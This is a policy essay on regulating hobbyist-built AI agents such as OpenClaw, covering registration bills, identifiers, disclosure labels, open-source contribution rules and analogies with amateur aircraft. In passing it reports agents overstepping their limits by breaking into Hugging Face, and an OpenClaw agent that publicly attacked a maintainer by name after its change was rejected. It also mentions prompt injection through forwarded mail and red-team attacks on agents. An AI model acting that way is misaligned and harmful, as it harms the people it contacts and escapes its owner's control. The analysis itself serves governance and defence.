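The June draft's definition of a provider expressly includes a user who operates an agent "on the user's own behalf". Before the woman's agent could use the new interface of an email service with more than 50 million US customers, she would have to register with the FTC, just as a company with a million customers would.

Many of the duties make little sense in her case. She would owe loyalty to herself, and she couldn't waive the requirement to keep records, even if nobody else would ever read them. She would, however, gain a right of access that hobbyists don't have now. The draft isn't entirely consistent, because it gives users a right to appoint agents "offered by" a registered provider, and someone who runs her own agent arguably doesn't offer it to anyone. But it would be strange to make her register for access and then deny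 it, so she probably has the right.

She could also avoid the register, because registration is required only to use the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. OpenClaw can already do this. Platforms might block such agents under their own terms, but they would have to detect them first.

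Warner released the draft for comment on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July, with no co-sponsors listed, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Later that month, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described it as pending there and expected the committee to change it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

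The introduced bill has the same title and length (25 pages) as the draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of it also matches the draft on the right of access, the duties, the FTC register and the certification bodies. This suggests that little changed, though the wording may differ. The firm says the bill assumes that consumers will get their agents from third-party providers, and doesn't mention the clause on people who run their own. Anyone relying on that clause would need to check it in the text of S. 5051.

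Warner cited the Hugging Face break-in when introducing the bill. The break-in is a poor example of what an access register can do, because the agents broke in instead of asking for permission. The register would be more useful against an ordinary fraudulent app that needs a platform's cooperation.

### Werbach's three tiers

The AI AGENT Act attracts registrations by offering access. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes offering legal protection instead. He starts from the premise that the law can't hold anyone accountable for an agent until it can identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and make sure money is available to settle the claim. He draws on the history of company registers, business numbers and identifiers for securities, all of which made complicated businesses easier for outsiders to identify.

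His scheme has three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier so that the legal system can recognise it. Standard registration creates a new kind of legal object, with defined attributes, and gives the people behind the agent legal protections to encourage them to register. This level is modelled on the limited company, whose owners normally risk only what they put in. As with companies, courts could set the protections aside if someone abused them.

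Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available for claims. A smart contract, a blockchain program that can make payments automatically, would hold the bond. The owner would also adopt a Ricardian contract, a legal agreement that both people and software can read, to govern disputes. Werbach expects the register to provide the information insurers need to price cover for agents. Insurance would then give owners another reason to register, so the system could sustain itself without a government mandate.

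A bond is a good remedy when owners can't pay. The former colleague could recover 900 dollars without suing a hobbyist. But a bond large enough for a widespread failure would be expensive. If all 40 of the woman's contacts had lost 900 dollars each, the claims would have come to 36,000 dollars, and a 5,000-dollar bond would have covered about 14 percent. If registration also limited her liability to the bond, her contacts would bear the rest. Limited liability is easier to justify for a business whose customers chose to deal with it than for the owner of an agent that writes to people who never agreed to deal with it.

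The tiers are probably too elaborate for most hobbyists. A woman with a 200-dollar spending limit has little reason to post a bond, and she may not know that she needs protection from liability. The second and third tiers would suit people who sell agents or do paid work with them.

### Identifiers for agents

A register is useful only if other people can match an agent to its entry. The most ambitious proposals draw on company law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that a court can't decide who is liable for an agent's act until it knows which agent did it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how a check could work. A bank considering a loan to a company looks it up in a state register, identifies its managers and contacts them to confirm their authority. An agent would instead present a credential signed with a secret cryptographic key, and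 the bank would check it against a public register and trace the owner. The agent would act through an "A-corp", a new type of legal entity that people and software govern with such keys.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to at least one identified legal person, who may be a human or a company. The paper's reason is that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission.

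ERC-8004, the most developed working example, shows that an identifier proves little on its own. It is a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, and its registers have been running since January 2026 on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each agent's identity is a token linked to a public file that declares what the agent is and can do. A second register collects feedback from clients, and a third records independent checks of the agent's work. The token's holder can transfer it, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good reputation without having earned it.

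The feedback appears mostly worthless as evidence of trust. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that on Ethereum and two other blockchains, more than 98 percent of feedback records contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The paper also looked for reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source, which suggests coordination but does not prove it.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | Rated agents left with no feedback after removing them |
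|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Fake reviewers are easy to create because new identities are easy to get. An Internet-Draft by Drake (a proposal that engineers circulate when developing internet standards) would make this harder by tying identities to hardware. At two of its assurance levels, each identity needs its own physical component that a manufacturer has vouched for, so someone who wanted 1,000 fake agents at those levels would need about 1,000 devices. The draft also has a level for software-only agents, so a hobbyist on a rented server could still take part, but a service would have less reason to trust the identity.

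If the owner of a self-built agent had already proved who they were, the hardware requirement would be a burden without much benefit. One verified person with ten agents is less of a problem than ten anonymous devices. Hardware would be more useful where people want to remain anonymous and a service only needs to limit how many identities each person can have.

### Accountability, recalls and counts

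The best argument for registration is that it could change owners' behaviour even if many of them never signed up. In the earlier liability example, an owner who skips checking outgoing messages faces expected costs of 20 + 200*s* dollars a year, where *s* is the share of victims who claim. Under a negligence rule, a careful owner's cost is 55 dollars, so checking is cheaper once *s* is above 17.5 percent. Under strict liability, the careful owner also pays 50*s* dollars in compensation, which raises the threshold to about 23 percent. A register that raised the share from one in ten to one in four would make checking cheaper under either rule, although the exact thresholds depend on invented costs.

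Registration would also help with recalls. If a skill turned out to steal passwords, the regulator could write to registered owners, including those who had stopped following the project's news. The letter would have to be short and tell them exactly what to do. Even then it might not work, because owners in the Ollama study rarely upgraded. An automatic warning from the framework would probably reach more people, so recalls alone don't justify collecting names.

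A register would help with statistics by providing a list of owners to sample for a survey of agent use or a random audit. The list would be incomplete and probably biased towards careful people, but better than scans of exposed instances, which tend to find careless owners. Calculating an accident rate also requires a count of accidents, which Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would help with. It would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents modelled on the aviation one, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

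Hadfield (2026) argues more broadly in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that registration of agents is part of the legal infrastructure governments need to make and apply rules at all. On this view, a government can start a register before it knows which limits or liability rules it wants. The argument is persuasive for a small register, but registers started this way tend to grow, which worries people who value their privacy.

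### Privacy, evasion and open development

A register listing each agent's accounts, skills and permissions would reveal more about its owner than an aircraft register does. If it were public, it would also give attackers a list of people whose home computers run agents that can access their email and spend their money. Even for aircraft, private owners have been able since 2025 to ask the FAA to withhold their names and addresses from the public.

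A bare identifier can also threaten privacy if every service receives the same one. Anyone who combined the services' records could follow a person's purchases, appointments and correspondence. Drone pilots made a similar objection to Remote ID, and in 2022 a federal appeals court rejected it, largely because flying a drone is visible to the public. That reasoning doesn't apply well to an agent that works inside a private mailbox.

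AI Frontiers recommends limiting the data that agent identifiers collect and setting clear rules about who may use it. A register could go further by giving an agent a different number for each service. It would hold the owner's name and disclose it only under a court order or after a documented loss. Services couldn't then enforce a combined cap on messages or spending, but this is a small drawback for a hobbyist's agent.

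The evasion objection is that criminals won't register. They can use stolen identities, pay others to register for them, or attack services that don't require registration. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as a limit of their own scheme. A register of builders that isn't linked to access would be especially weak, because it would list careful people and miss the rest.

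Open-source developers object that some of OpenClaw's many volunteer contributors would stop if they had to register before sharing a change. Students and people who prefer to work under a pseudonym would be the first to leave. A long approval process would also favour large companies, which can wait more easily. The AI AGENT Act would reduce this problem if the FTC let people register by self-attestation and use their agents during evaluation. The draft does not clearly say whether they could use their agents during that time.

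These objections are strong against requiring everyone who installs a framework to register, but much weaker against requiring registration for access to accounts at large services. Under the second rule, people could still experiment anonymously with an agent on their own files, much as nobody has to register a 200-gram hobby drone.

### What the drone record suggests

The FAA's first choice, to register each hobbyist once instead of each drone, was a good one, and it matters even more for agents because people can copy them for free. The FAA also exempted toys by setting a threshold based on potential harm. The threshold for agents could be sending messages or spending money through a large service without the owner's approval.

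*Taylor v. Huerta* shows the risk of setting up a register without waiting for a legislature to authorize it. If the agency's legal authority is doubtful, a court may strike down the register after hundreds of thousands of people have joined, and the agency may then have to offer to delete their data. An agency would be wise to get explicit authority first, with limits on what data it may collect.

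The long delay before Remote ID is probably the most useful part of the record. For years the FAA had a list of drone owners, but bystanders had no practical way to match a drone overhead to an entry on it. A register of agent builders would have the same problem if it opened before email hosts, banks and platforms could check registrations automatically. Starting with a working credential and a few willing services would be better than starting with a national list.

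Registering agents should aim to make their owners reachable. Promising fewer accidents would be rash, because drone registration has not been shown to reduce them. In the woman's case, she would register once, for free, and her agent would use its own credential with her email host. If it then sent 40 fraudulent messages, the host could suspend that credential, leave her own access alone and tell her what had happened. The register would matter most to victims who did not know her. Her colleague could also use it to identify her, but would more likely just phone her.

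## Telling other people what the agent is and how it behaves

A register helps people find an agent's owner after something has gone wrong, while disclosure gives them information early enough to act on it. Someone who receives an email from an agent mainly needs to know whether a person has read it and how to reach that person. Someone who installs a copy of the agent needs to know what it can do and where it has failed. Regulators and researchers need the same facts about many agents, in a form they can compare.

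### The placard, the warning and the flight manual

US marking rules have long required the word "experimental" near each entrance to an amateur-built aircraft's cabin or cockpit, in letters at least two inches high. The pilot must tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental. Its operating limitations normally also require a placard warning passengers that it doesn't meet the federal safety rules for standard aircraft. Passengers get these notices while they can still decline to fly. The notices don't help people under the flight path. The FAA protects them by restricting where the aircraft flies.

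People who hear from an agent didn't choose to deal with it, but once they know what it is, they can ignore it or decline to share a bank account number.

A flight manual gives whoever flies the aircraft its speeds, limits and emergency procedures. For a factory-built aircraft, the manufacturer writes the manual and the FAA approves it. An amateur builder should write one from the results of the Phase I flight tests, but the NTSB found that some don't, because nobody reviews the test results. The builder still knows how the aircraft's systems fit together. A later owner may have neither the manual nor that knowledge, which helps to explain the NTSB's concern about accidents on first flights after a sale.

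In March 2011 a pilot in Florida suffered minor injuries when he crashed an amphibious Aventura II after take-off, on the way to an air show where the aircraft was to be auctioned. An FAA inspector found no checklist, no speeds posted in the cockpit and no coloured ranges on the airspeed indicator. That August, a pilot in Ohio died in a Lancair 235 that he had bought from its builder 11 months earlier and had reportedly not flown since. The aircraft had flown 1,131 hours since 1990, but it was new to him. The NTSB doesn't say whether the aircraft had a manual.

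The NTSB wanted the FAA to review an aircraft's operating limitations and supporting documents whenever someone registered or re-registered it. In Kitplanes' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety Study*, Ron Wanttaja agreed that good manuals would reduce accidents but called this recommendation unfortunate. Owners had to re-register every three years at the time, so the FAA would have reviewed every homebuilt repeatedly, and a buyer could have found that the FAA no longer approved the aircraft. He also pointed out that large kit makers could give their customers a template, while some people who build from plans would find writing the manual harder than building the aircraft. A record describing an agent should therefore be short, and software should fill in as much of it as possible.

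### What the law requires an agent's contacts to know

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed only one Article 50 duty, the requirement to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and only for systems already on the market. Those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so both duties now apply. Machine-readable marks help software detect AI text, but they don't help a person reading an email recognise it.

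*Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists four conditions for the duty to inform people. The software must be an AI system, its purpose must include interacting with people, the communication must be direct, and the other party must be a person. An agent that only drafts emails for its owner to send would probably fail the third condition. The agent in the invented example sends email itself, so it probably meets all four. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, which William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* describes as narrow. The exception is unlikely to cover an email sent in the woman's own name.

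Only providers have this duty, and the Act leaves it unclear whether someone who assembles an agent at home is one. If the woman isn't a provider, someone else must have the duty. The open-source exemption doesn't cover transparency duties, but OpenClaw's maintainers could argue that a framework without a model isn't yet an AI system, and the model provider could argue that it didn't design the agent. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over appointment emails, but adding a label would settle the question with almost no effort.

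American state laws are narrower. California's bot law, in force since 2019, covers private people as well as companies, but it prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity only when the aim is to promote a sale or influence a vote. It wouldn't apply when the woman's agent books a dentist appointment, but it might if she had the agent pose as her to sell a sofa online. Utah and Maine have disclosure laws for businesses that use AI to deal with consumers, but these wouldn't normally apply to a private person.

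A good label would include more than these laws require. The woman's agent could end each message she hasn't read with "An AI agent sent this for me and I haven't read it. To reach me, phone this number." The label includes a phone number because a hijacked agent could intercept an emailed reply. Messages she has read and approved don't need the label, since she can answer for them.

### A one-page record for a shared agent

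Suppose the woman gives a copy of her agent to her brother. The record below has the six entries he would need most, with invented details.

| Entry | Example agent, 14 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Rented model, with its full name and version date; OpenClaw 2.0, code unaltered |
| Skills and their sources | Price comparison 1.4, invoice filing 2.1 and appointment booking 0.9, from three authors on ClawHub |
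| Permissions | Reads the whole inbox; writes to five people a day without approval; spends up to 200 dollars a month; runs commands under a separate user account |
| Tests passed | All eight tasks in the home trial; 19 of 20 routine jobs correct (pass mark 18); obeyed none of 20 hidden instructions (pass mark none) |
| Known failures | Books the wrong hour when the sender is in another time zone. Obeyed an instruction in a forwarded email during its first trial, so forwarded mail now waits for approval |
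| Contact | An email address that she reads herself; she will answer questions until June 2027 |

Before sharing the copy, she should remove her passwords and the agent's memory files, which may contain other people's private details. Her brother still has to run the trial himself because he is a new operator, but he can see from the record where to look first. The known failures are probably the most useful entry and the one builders are most likely to leave blank. If she has found none, she should write "none in 20 attempts", because "none" alone could mean she never looked.

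*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar record for proposed software changes. Fifteen participants, each helped by an AI agent, reviewed five changes. For some changes they had only ordinary materials, and for others they also had a structured record of the risks, the tests, any missing evidence and whether a person had confirmed it. Reviewers correctly reported the project's own risk level in 37 of 38 reviews with the record and 15 of 37 without it. The comparison favours the record, which contained the risk information that reviewers had to report. The ordinary materials were enough for a low-risk change to documentation, so an agent that only writes drafts could probably have a much shorter record. One participant wanted a layout like a medical test report, with required and actual values together, which is why the table above includes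 pass marks.

In a second trial, AI agents drafted 45 such records and people confirmed them. All 45 final versions had the core facts right. But nobody changed the substance of a draft, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have caught a mistake. If the woman's agent fills in its own record, she should at least check the permissions and test results against the settings and her notes.

### Disclosure rules in open-source projects

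Open-source projects have in effect been testing disclosure. Strangers send them proposed changes, called pull requests on GitHub, and maintainers at many projects now want to know whether AI helped. *To Ban or not to Ban* (2026) explains that labeling AI-assisted changes helps maintainers decide how closely to check them.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions. About 83 percent of the policies allowed or encouraged AI-assisted code, and 49 percent required contributors to disclose it. Another 5 percent said disclosure was unnecessary, and the rest didn't mention it. An earlier round of the research, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), found 118 policies in 1,000 projects.

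The projects have not agreed on a format. Most that specify a place want the disclosure in the pull request description, while others want it in each commit message. Some require an "Assisted-by" line and forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that some coding agents add automatically. The Linux kernel stopped requiring model names to avoid giving AI companies free advertising. Only 7 percent of the stated requirements concerned the model version, which someone installing an agent would need to know. A person who sends changes to ten projects may have to follow ten different rules, and an agent that contacts hundreds of people would need a single standard label.

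Hora and colleagues found that more of the projects' policies banned AI-written comments and discussion (28 percent) than AI-assisted code (15 percent). Maintainers can test code no matter who wrote it, but in a conversation they want to deal with the person responsible. Many people who receive an agent's email probably want that too.

Gao and colleagues audited a smaller set of 50 projects, chosen for variety, as of June 2026. Half had at least one rule or other provision about AI contributions, and 58 percent had instruction files for coding agents. Only 4 percent asked for evidence to support AI-assisted or high-risk changes. No project had a single arrangement covering risk levels, evidence, human responsibility and review. That last result depends on a demanding definition, and the researchers were proposing a product to fill the gap. The 4 percent figure doesn't depend on that definition.

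A case from February 2026 shows why a label needs to name a responsible person. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent, using the name crabby-rathbun, that sent changes to two Python projects, matplotlib and SymPy. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the matplotlib change under the project's ban on autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. SymPy's policy was written for AI operated by a human who would answer for it, so it didn't fit the case. Shambaugh needed the name of someone who could stop the agent, which a label saying only "AI-generated" would not have provided. Several projects have since banned OpenClaw agents by name.

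### Whether people disclose

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work. It found 1,786 up to July 2026, in 76 projects. Only 13.9 percent of the contributors had disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6 percent did so after a maintainer asked.

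This result doesn't show how often contributors in general comply with disclosure rules, because the sample left out those who disclosed AI use and sent good work, not every project had a disclosure rule, and maintainers may have wrongly blamed AI for some poor work by beginners. But it suggests that a disclosure rule works worst with careless contributors, whose work most needs checking.

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) reports a higher figure from a more general sample. Of 14,300 saved changes that mentioned AI tools, 29.5 percent explicitly credited AI. This overstates disclosure, because the search could not find AI-assisted changes that never mentioned AI. The rate was 80.5 percent for changes involving Claude and 9.0 percent for GitHub's Copilot. It is more likely that some coding tools add a credit line by default than that users of the two tools differ so much in honesty.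 If so, the default settings of an agent framework will probably affect disclosure more than any appeal to builders.

Researchers who count labels face the same difficulty. Gao and colleagues found visible traces of AI help in 8.4 percent of 23,237 pull requests, but in 68.8 percent of those from the ClickHouse project. The difference may reflect how often people keep the labels as much as how often they use AI, so regulators shouldn't use a count of labelled messages to estimate how many agents are in use.

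### Whether disclosure changes what readers do

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's rank and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. A junior job title lowered ratings of both the code and its author. Almost all the engineers themselves used AI to write code. Earlier experiments they review found a penalty for disclosing AI use, and in one of them the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

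These results are reassuring for people who worry that being honest about using AI will count against them, at least among colleagues who use it too. They may disappoint maintainers who hope a label will prompt closer checking. Some reviewers may have missed the label, which was part of the message describing the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 software practitioners reported that they valued clear statements of who was responsible for AI-written changes, but people don't always act on what they say they value. Kraishan found that changes crediting AI received 23 percent more questions, although those changes may have differed in other ways too.

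None of these studies measured whether disclosure prevented harm, and software reviewers' reactions are weak evidence of how a dentist's receptionist would react. People who rarely use AI may trust a labelled email less, which would give the woman a reason to remove the label. The best argument for labelling is that people are entitled to know what they are dealing with. A regulator shouldn't count on labels to reduce fraud or accidents.

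### Missing, false and ignored labels

A fraudster won't label an agent, so a missing label means little unless most honest agents have one. Suppose a plumber gets 1,000 emails a month, 300 of them from agents. If 30 percent of the agents' emails are labelled, 210 of the 910 unlabelled emails, or 23 percent, come from agents. If 90 percent are labelled, that share falls to about 4 percent. The plumber might then trust unlabelled emails more, which would make an unlabelled agent more useful to a fraudster.

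Punishing people for missing labels also leads to false accusations. Raskin and colleagues found 117 pull requests that maintainers said they had marked or closed because the work looked AI-generated. Deno, a software project in Hora and colleagues' sample, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI but rejects work if it suspects they hid that use. The promise gives people a reason to be honest, but acting on suspicion alone is risky. Penalties for unlabeled agents should rest on better evidence than writing style, and the email host's records are one example. A label also shouldn't excuse the agent's owner, who could otherwise send an abusive message and blame the agent.

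People also stop reading warnings they see all the time. A passenger may see the placard in an amateur-built aircraft once a year, while an office worker could get dozens of labelled emails a day. If every message spell-checked with AI carries the same footer, readers will learn to skip it. This is another reason to label only messages that no person has read. A request for money or personal data should have the notice at the top.

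### What disclosure gives an attacker

Strangers who see the woman's label learn that software reads her mail and can act on it, which is useful to anyone planning a prompt injection. She can reduce the risk by putting the label only on messages the agent sends to people she has chosen, and not letting the agent reply automatically to unknown senders. Hiding the agent altogether would offer little protection, because attackers can send the same hidden instructions to thousands of addresses at almost no cost.

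The one-page record is more sensitive because its list of exact versions, permissions and known failures shows an attacker which weaknesses to try. The woman's contacts don't need it, so she should give it only to people who install the agent. If she offers the agent for public download, attackers can read the record too, so she should describe each failure and how to avoid it without including the text that caused it. She should report faults in the framework or a skill privately to its developers first.

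Regulators and researchers can receive the full record confidentially, for example with an incident report, and publish only totals. A researcher could then report how many agents with a certain skill had leaked data without revealing who owned them.

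## What framework makers, model providers and builder groups can do

The NTSB concluded in 2012 that the safety of amateur-built aircraft is managed more by builders, owners and kit makers than through FAA requirements. The safety of self-built agents depends even more on private effort, because no agency inspects them. Framework maintainers choose the settings that every new owner starts with, and a model provider can cut off a customer whose agent does harm. Aviation has decades of experience with such private help, but much less proof that it works.

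### Counselors, clubs and kit makers

The EAA developed its technical counselor programme in 1965. Counselors are experienced builders, restorers and mechanics who visit other people's projects without charge, and only when the builder asks. According to Kitplanes' *Down to Earth*, good times for a visit are just before the builder closes the wings or mounts the engine, and the EAA recommends at least three visits. Counselors cannot fail an aircraft, but they were the most common inspectors of unfinished aircraft in the EAA's 2011 survey.

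Flight advisors help pilots in a similar way. They assess a pilot's skill, help plan the first flights and suggest training, but they usually don't teach. Buttles (2016), in *Tech Counselor/Flight Advisor Program Spotlight*, counted more than 1,000 counselors and 500 advisors. The government relies on them too. A safety brochure on the FAA's website tells pilots to call their local EAA chapter.

In type clubs, owners of the same design can warn each other about its faults. In 2011 several clubs, the EAA and pilot groups announced a coalition that would find pilots moving to a new aircraft and send them safety information about that model. Kit makers issue service notices when they find a faulty part, though the owner generally decides whether to act on them. Some kit makers also help with testing. Van's Aircraft publishes a template and sample results for test-flying its RV-12.

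Kit makers also offer some transition training, which prepares a pilot for an unfamiliar aircraft. In the 2011 survey, 13 percent of kit builders had trained with the kit's maker before their first flight, while 26 percent had trained with a flight instructor and 21 percent with the owner of an identical aircraft. Federal rules made such training harder to find because owners needed special permission to charge for lessons in their own experimental aircraft. The NTSB found that the guidance on getting this permission was poor and varied between FAA regions. A regulator who wants volunteers to help agent builders should check for similar obstacles before writing new duties.

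### Whether the help lowers accident rates

The EAA says only that the fall in fatal accidents "coincides with" the growth of its programmes. Since September 2014, one of these programmes has let a second qualified pilot join some test flights. EAA (2026) says this programme did contribute to a fall in the fatal accident rate of amateur-built aircraft, from 5.66 per 100,000 hours in 2012 to 1.94 in 2023.

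The programme can explain only a small part of that fall. It applies to Phase I, which accounted for eight of the 54 fatal accidents in 2011, or about 15 percent. If the share was similar in 2012, preventing every fatal accident in Phase I would have lowered the rate from 5.66 to about 4.8. The skills builders gained might also have prevented some later accidents, but hardly enough to account for the rest of the fall. Fatal accidents were also falling before the programme began. AVweb's *EAA* reports a drop from 73 to 55 for all experimental aircraft between 2012 and 2013, and says nobody yet knew whether people had simply flown less.

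Comparing builders who had help with those who didn't would also be misleading, because careful people are more likely to ask for help. Suppose 600 careful builders each have a 1 percent chance of an accident and 400 careless ones each have a 3 percent chance. Suppose also that 80 percent of the careful builders and 20 percent of the careless ones ask for help. Even if the help does nothing, the helped group will have an accident rate of about 1.3 percent and the others about 2.5 percent.

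Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection is common. In *EAA Technical Counselor*, a post on a builders' forum, KatanaPilot reports that some long-serving counselors say no builder has ever contacted them. According to AOPA, many of the pilots in the 2011 accidents had never read an operating handbook for the aircraft they were flying. Among people who had built from kits, 64 percent trained before the first flight, compared with 37 percent of those who had built from plans and 24 percent of those who had designed their own aircraft. The designers probably needed practice most, but they had no identical aircraft to practise in.

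Insurers reach some of the people who wouldn't ask for advice. They required training for 37 percent of the kit builders in the survey, and pilots who use a flight advisor often qualify for better insurance cover on their first flight. To find out how much the advice itself helps, the EAA could offer visits to a random half of the builders who register a new project and compare the two groups' later accidents. Because accidents are rare, this comparison would need thousands of builders, but the EAA could compare faults found at the final inspection much sooner.

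### OpenClaw's defaults

The closest thing to a counselor for agents is the occasional local expert. The OpenClaw blog describes one, a man from a family pest-control company in Florida who helps small businesses set up the software. Most owners won't have such help, so the default settings matter more.

OpenClaw's defaults protect an owner fairly well against strangers. A normal installation refuses connections from other computers and, on most chat services, sends unknown senders a pairing code instead of a reply from the agent, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. There are exceptions. Ready-made container versions, for example, listen to the network by default, so their owners need to set up a password or other login.

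The defaults restrain the agent much less. In October, after version 2.0, the default in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* was still "Full Access". An agent with this access can run commands and make permitted changes to its own settings without approval.

Another default lets an agent that can send messages carry a conversation from one chat service to another. Upgrading turns it on for every installation whose owner hasn't chosen otherwise. An update can therefore widen what an agent may do without its owner changing any settings, and an owner relying on an earlier test may not notice.

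The maintainers have a good reason not to require approval for everything. In their May security plan on the OpenClaw blog, they explain that approval requests arrive faster than people can read them, so users turn them off or stop paying attention. The maintainers have since offered a compromise called auto mode, described in the July version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. Commands on an approved list run at once, an automatic reviewer considers the others, and a person decides when the reviewer doesn't. Owners have to turn this mode on. A better default would require approval only for the few actions that reach new people, spend money or delete data.

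Steinberger has complained on the OpenClaw blog that *Agents of Chaos*, the study in which researchers attacked OpenClaw agents for two weeks, gave a false picture of ordinary use. The researchers had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad access to commands and let strangers use software meant for one trusted person. His point about strangers is fair, but the maintainers' documentation lists full access without a sandbox (an isolated place to run commands) as a common pattern for a personal agent, so the test partly resembled a real home set-up.

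OpenClaw also has a security audit, a single command that checks the settings for known mistakes and can fix some of them. It takes less time and effort than a counselor's visit, but as with the visit, the owners most likely to use it are the careful ones. If the framework ran the audit each time it started and showed any serious problem in the owner's chat, it would also reach people who have never opened the documentation.

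### Screening skills

ClawHub's screening has improved a lot since the malicious skills of early 2026. It first added scans by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. In June it added a scanner from Nvidia and a "skill card" showing what each skill does and where it came from, and in the autumn it added Tencent's scanner. ClawHub can label each version of an add-on as clean, suspicious, quarantined or malicious, and it blocks installation of those labeled quarantined or malicious.

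This helps people who read nothing, but the scanners make mistakes in both directions. In one month last spring, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, of which about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Xiong and Zhang found that every scanner they compared missed many of the skills that worried human reviewers. Stricter scanners would catch more bad skills but also lead to more appeals.

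Owners can avoid ClawHub by installing an add-on from GitHub or from a file that someone sends them. OpenClaw warns them before they install a plugin from a new source, but has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code on the owner's computer. An owner can supply a program that reviews each installation, but few home users will. The installation process has also had faults. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) records that, before a release at the end of March, a failed security scan didn't stop a plugin from installing if the owner continued despite the warning.

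### Getting fixes to owners

heise's *Constant patching* reported in April that OpenClaw was receiving security updates several times a week, and advised users to look for them regularly, if not daily. Few people will do that for long. Yet OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* shows that automatic installation was still off by default in September. By contrast, the standard installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, updates itself in the background.

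When an owner turns on automatic updates on the stable channel, OpenClaw waits a while after each release and staggers the installations, so a bad version doesn't reach everyone at once. It also waits up to 15 minutes for the agent to finish its current work. A separate "extended-stable" channel is meant for critical work, but it never installs updates by itself. Updating the framework on that channel also leaves third-party plugins unchanged, so a fault in one can persist through several updates.

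Automatic updates also carry risks. The OpenClaw blog describes a "rough week" around two releases in late April, and an attacker who gets malicious code into an official update, as happened with Cline, would reach more people if updates install automatically. To reduce that risk, the maintainers have changed how they publish. Steinberger used to release new versions alone, but by spring a second employee was helping, and each release had to pass scripted checks before someone approved it. OpenClaw's Mac app also has a cryptographic signature, which lets a computer verify who published it but can't show that the code is safe.

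On balance, security fixes should install automatically after a short delay unless the owner opts out, while new powers should require the owner's consent. An automatic update that breaks an agent is annoying, but the owner will normally notice the problem. A missing fix is easy to overlook, as the Ollama study suggests.

### OpenClaw Enterprise

The strongest controls are going to organisations. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced a version of OpenClaw for companies that manage many agents. It adds firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, detailed permissions, records for auditors, and reviews by a language model. The project began at OpenAI, which gave it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and Nvidia have helped develop it. In late September it was suitable for internal pilots, and the foundation planned to finish it before the end of the year.

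Lin says the project exists because most corporate IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw by default. Companies can demand better security because they can refuse to use the software, and they have staff to run it. The woman in the invented example has neither advantage. She could install the enterprise version for free, but it is a poor fit for a spare laptop. The maintainers would help her more by building a few of its protections into the ordinary version and turning them on.

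### What anyone has measured

The published figures don't show whether these changes have reduced harm to owners or to the people their agents contact. Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. He also wrote that new reports had dropped significantly, which may be due to better code, fewer people looking for flaws, or clearer rules that discouraged weak reports.

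The maintainers could publish better evidence with little effort. They could report how many times people downloaded each malicious skill from ClawHub before its removal, and how long the removal took. OpenClaw already collects optional, anonymous statistics about which features people use. If it also recorded whether automatic updates and command approvals are on, the statistics would show how many owners keep the defaults, although owners who share statistics may not be typical.

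### How far a model provider can reach

A model provider can set terms for its customers whichever framework they use. Commercial providers generally ban fraud and malware, and they can suspend the accounts of customers who break the rules. They can also decide whether a subscription to their own app covers use through someone else's framework. A provider could also refuse requests from framework versions with a serious known flaw, although a modified framework could report a false version number.

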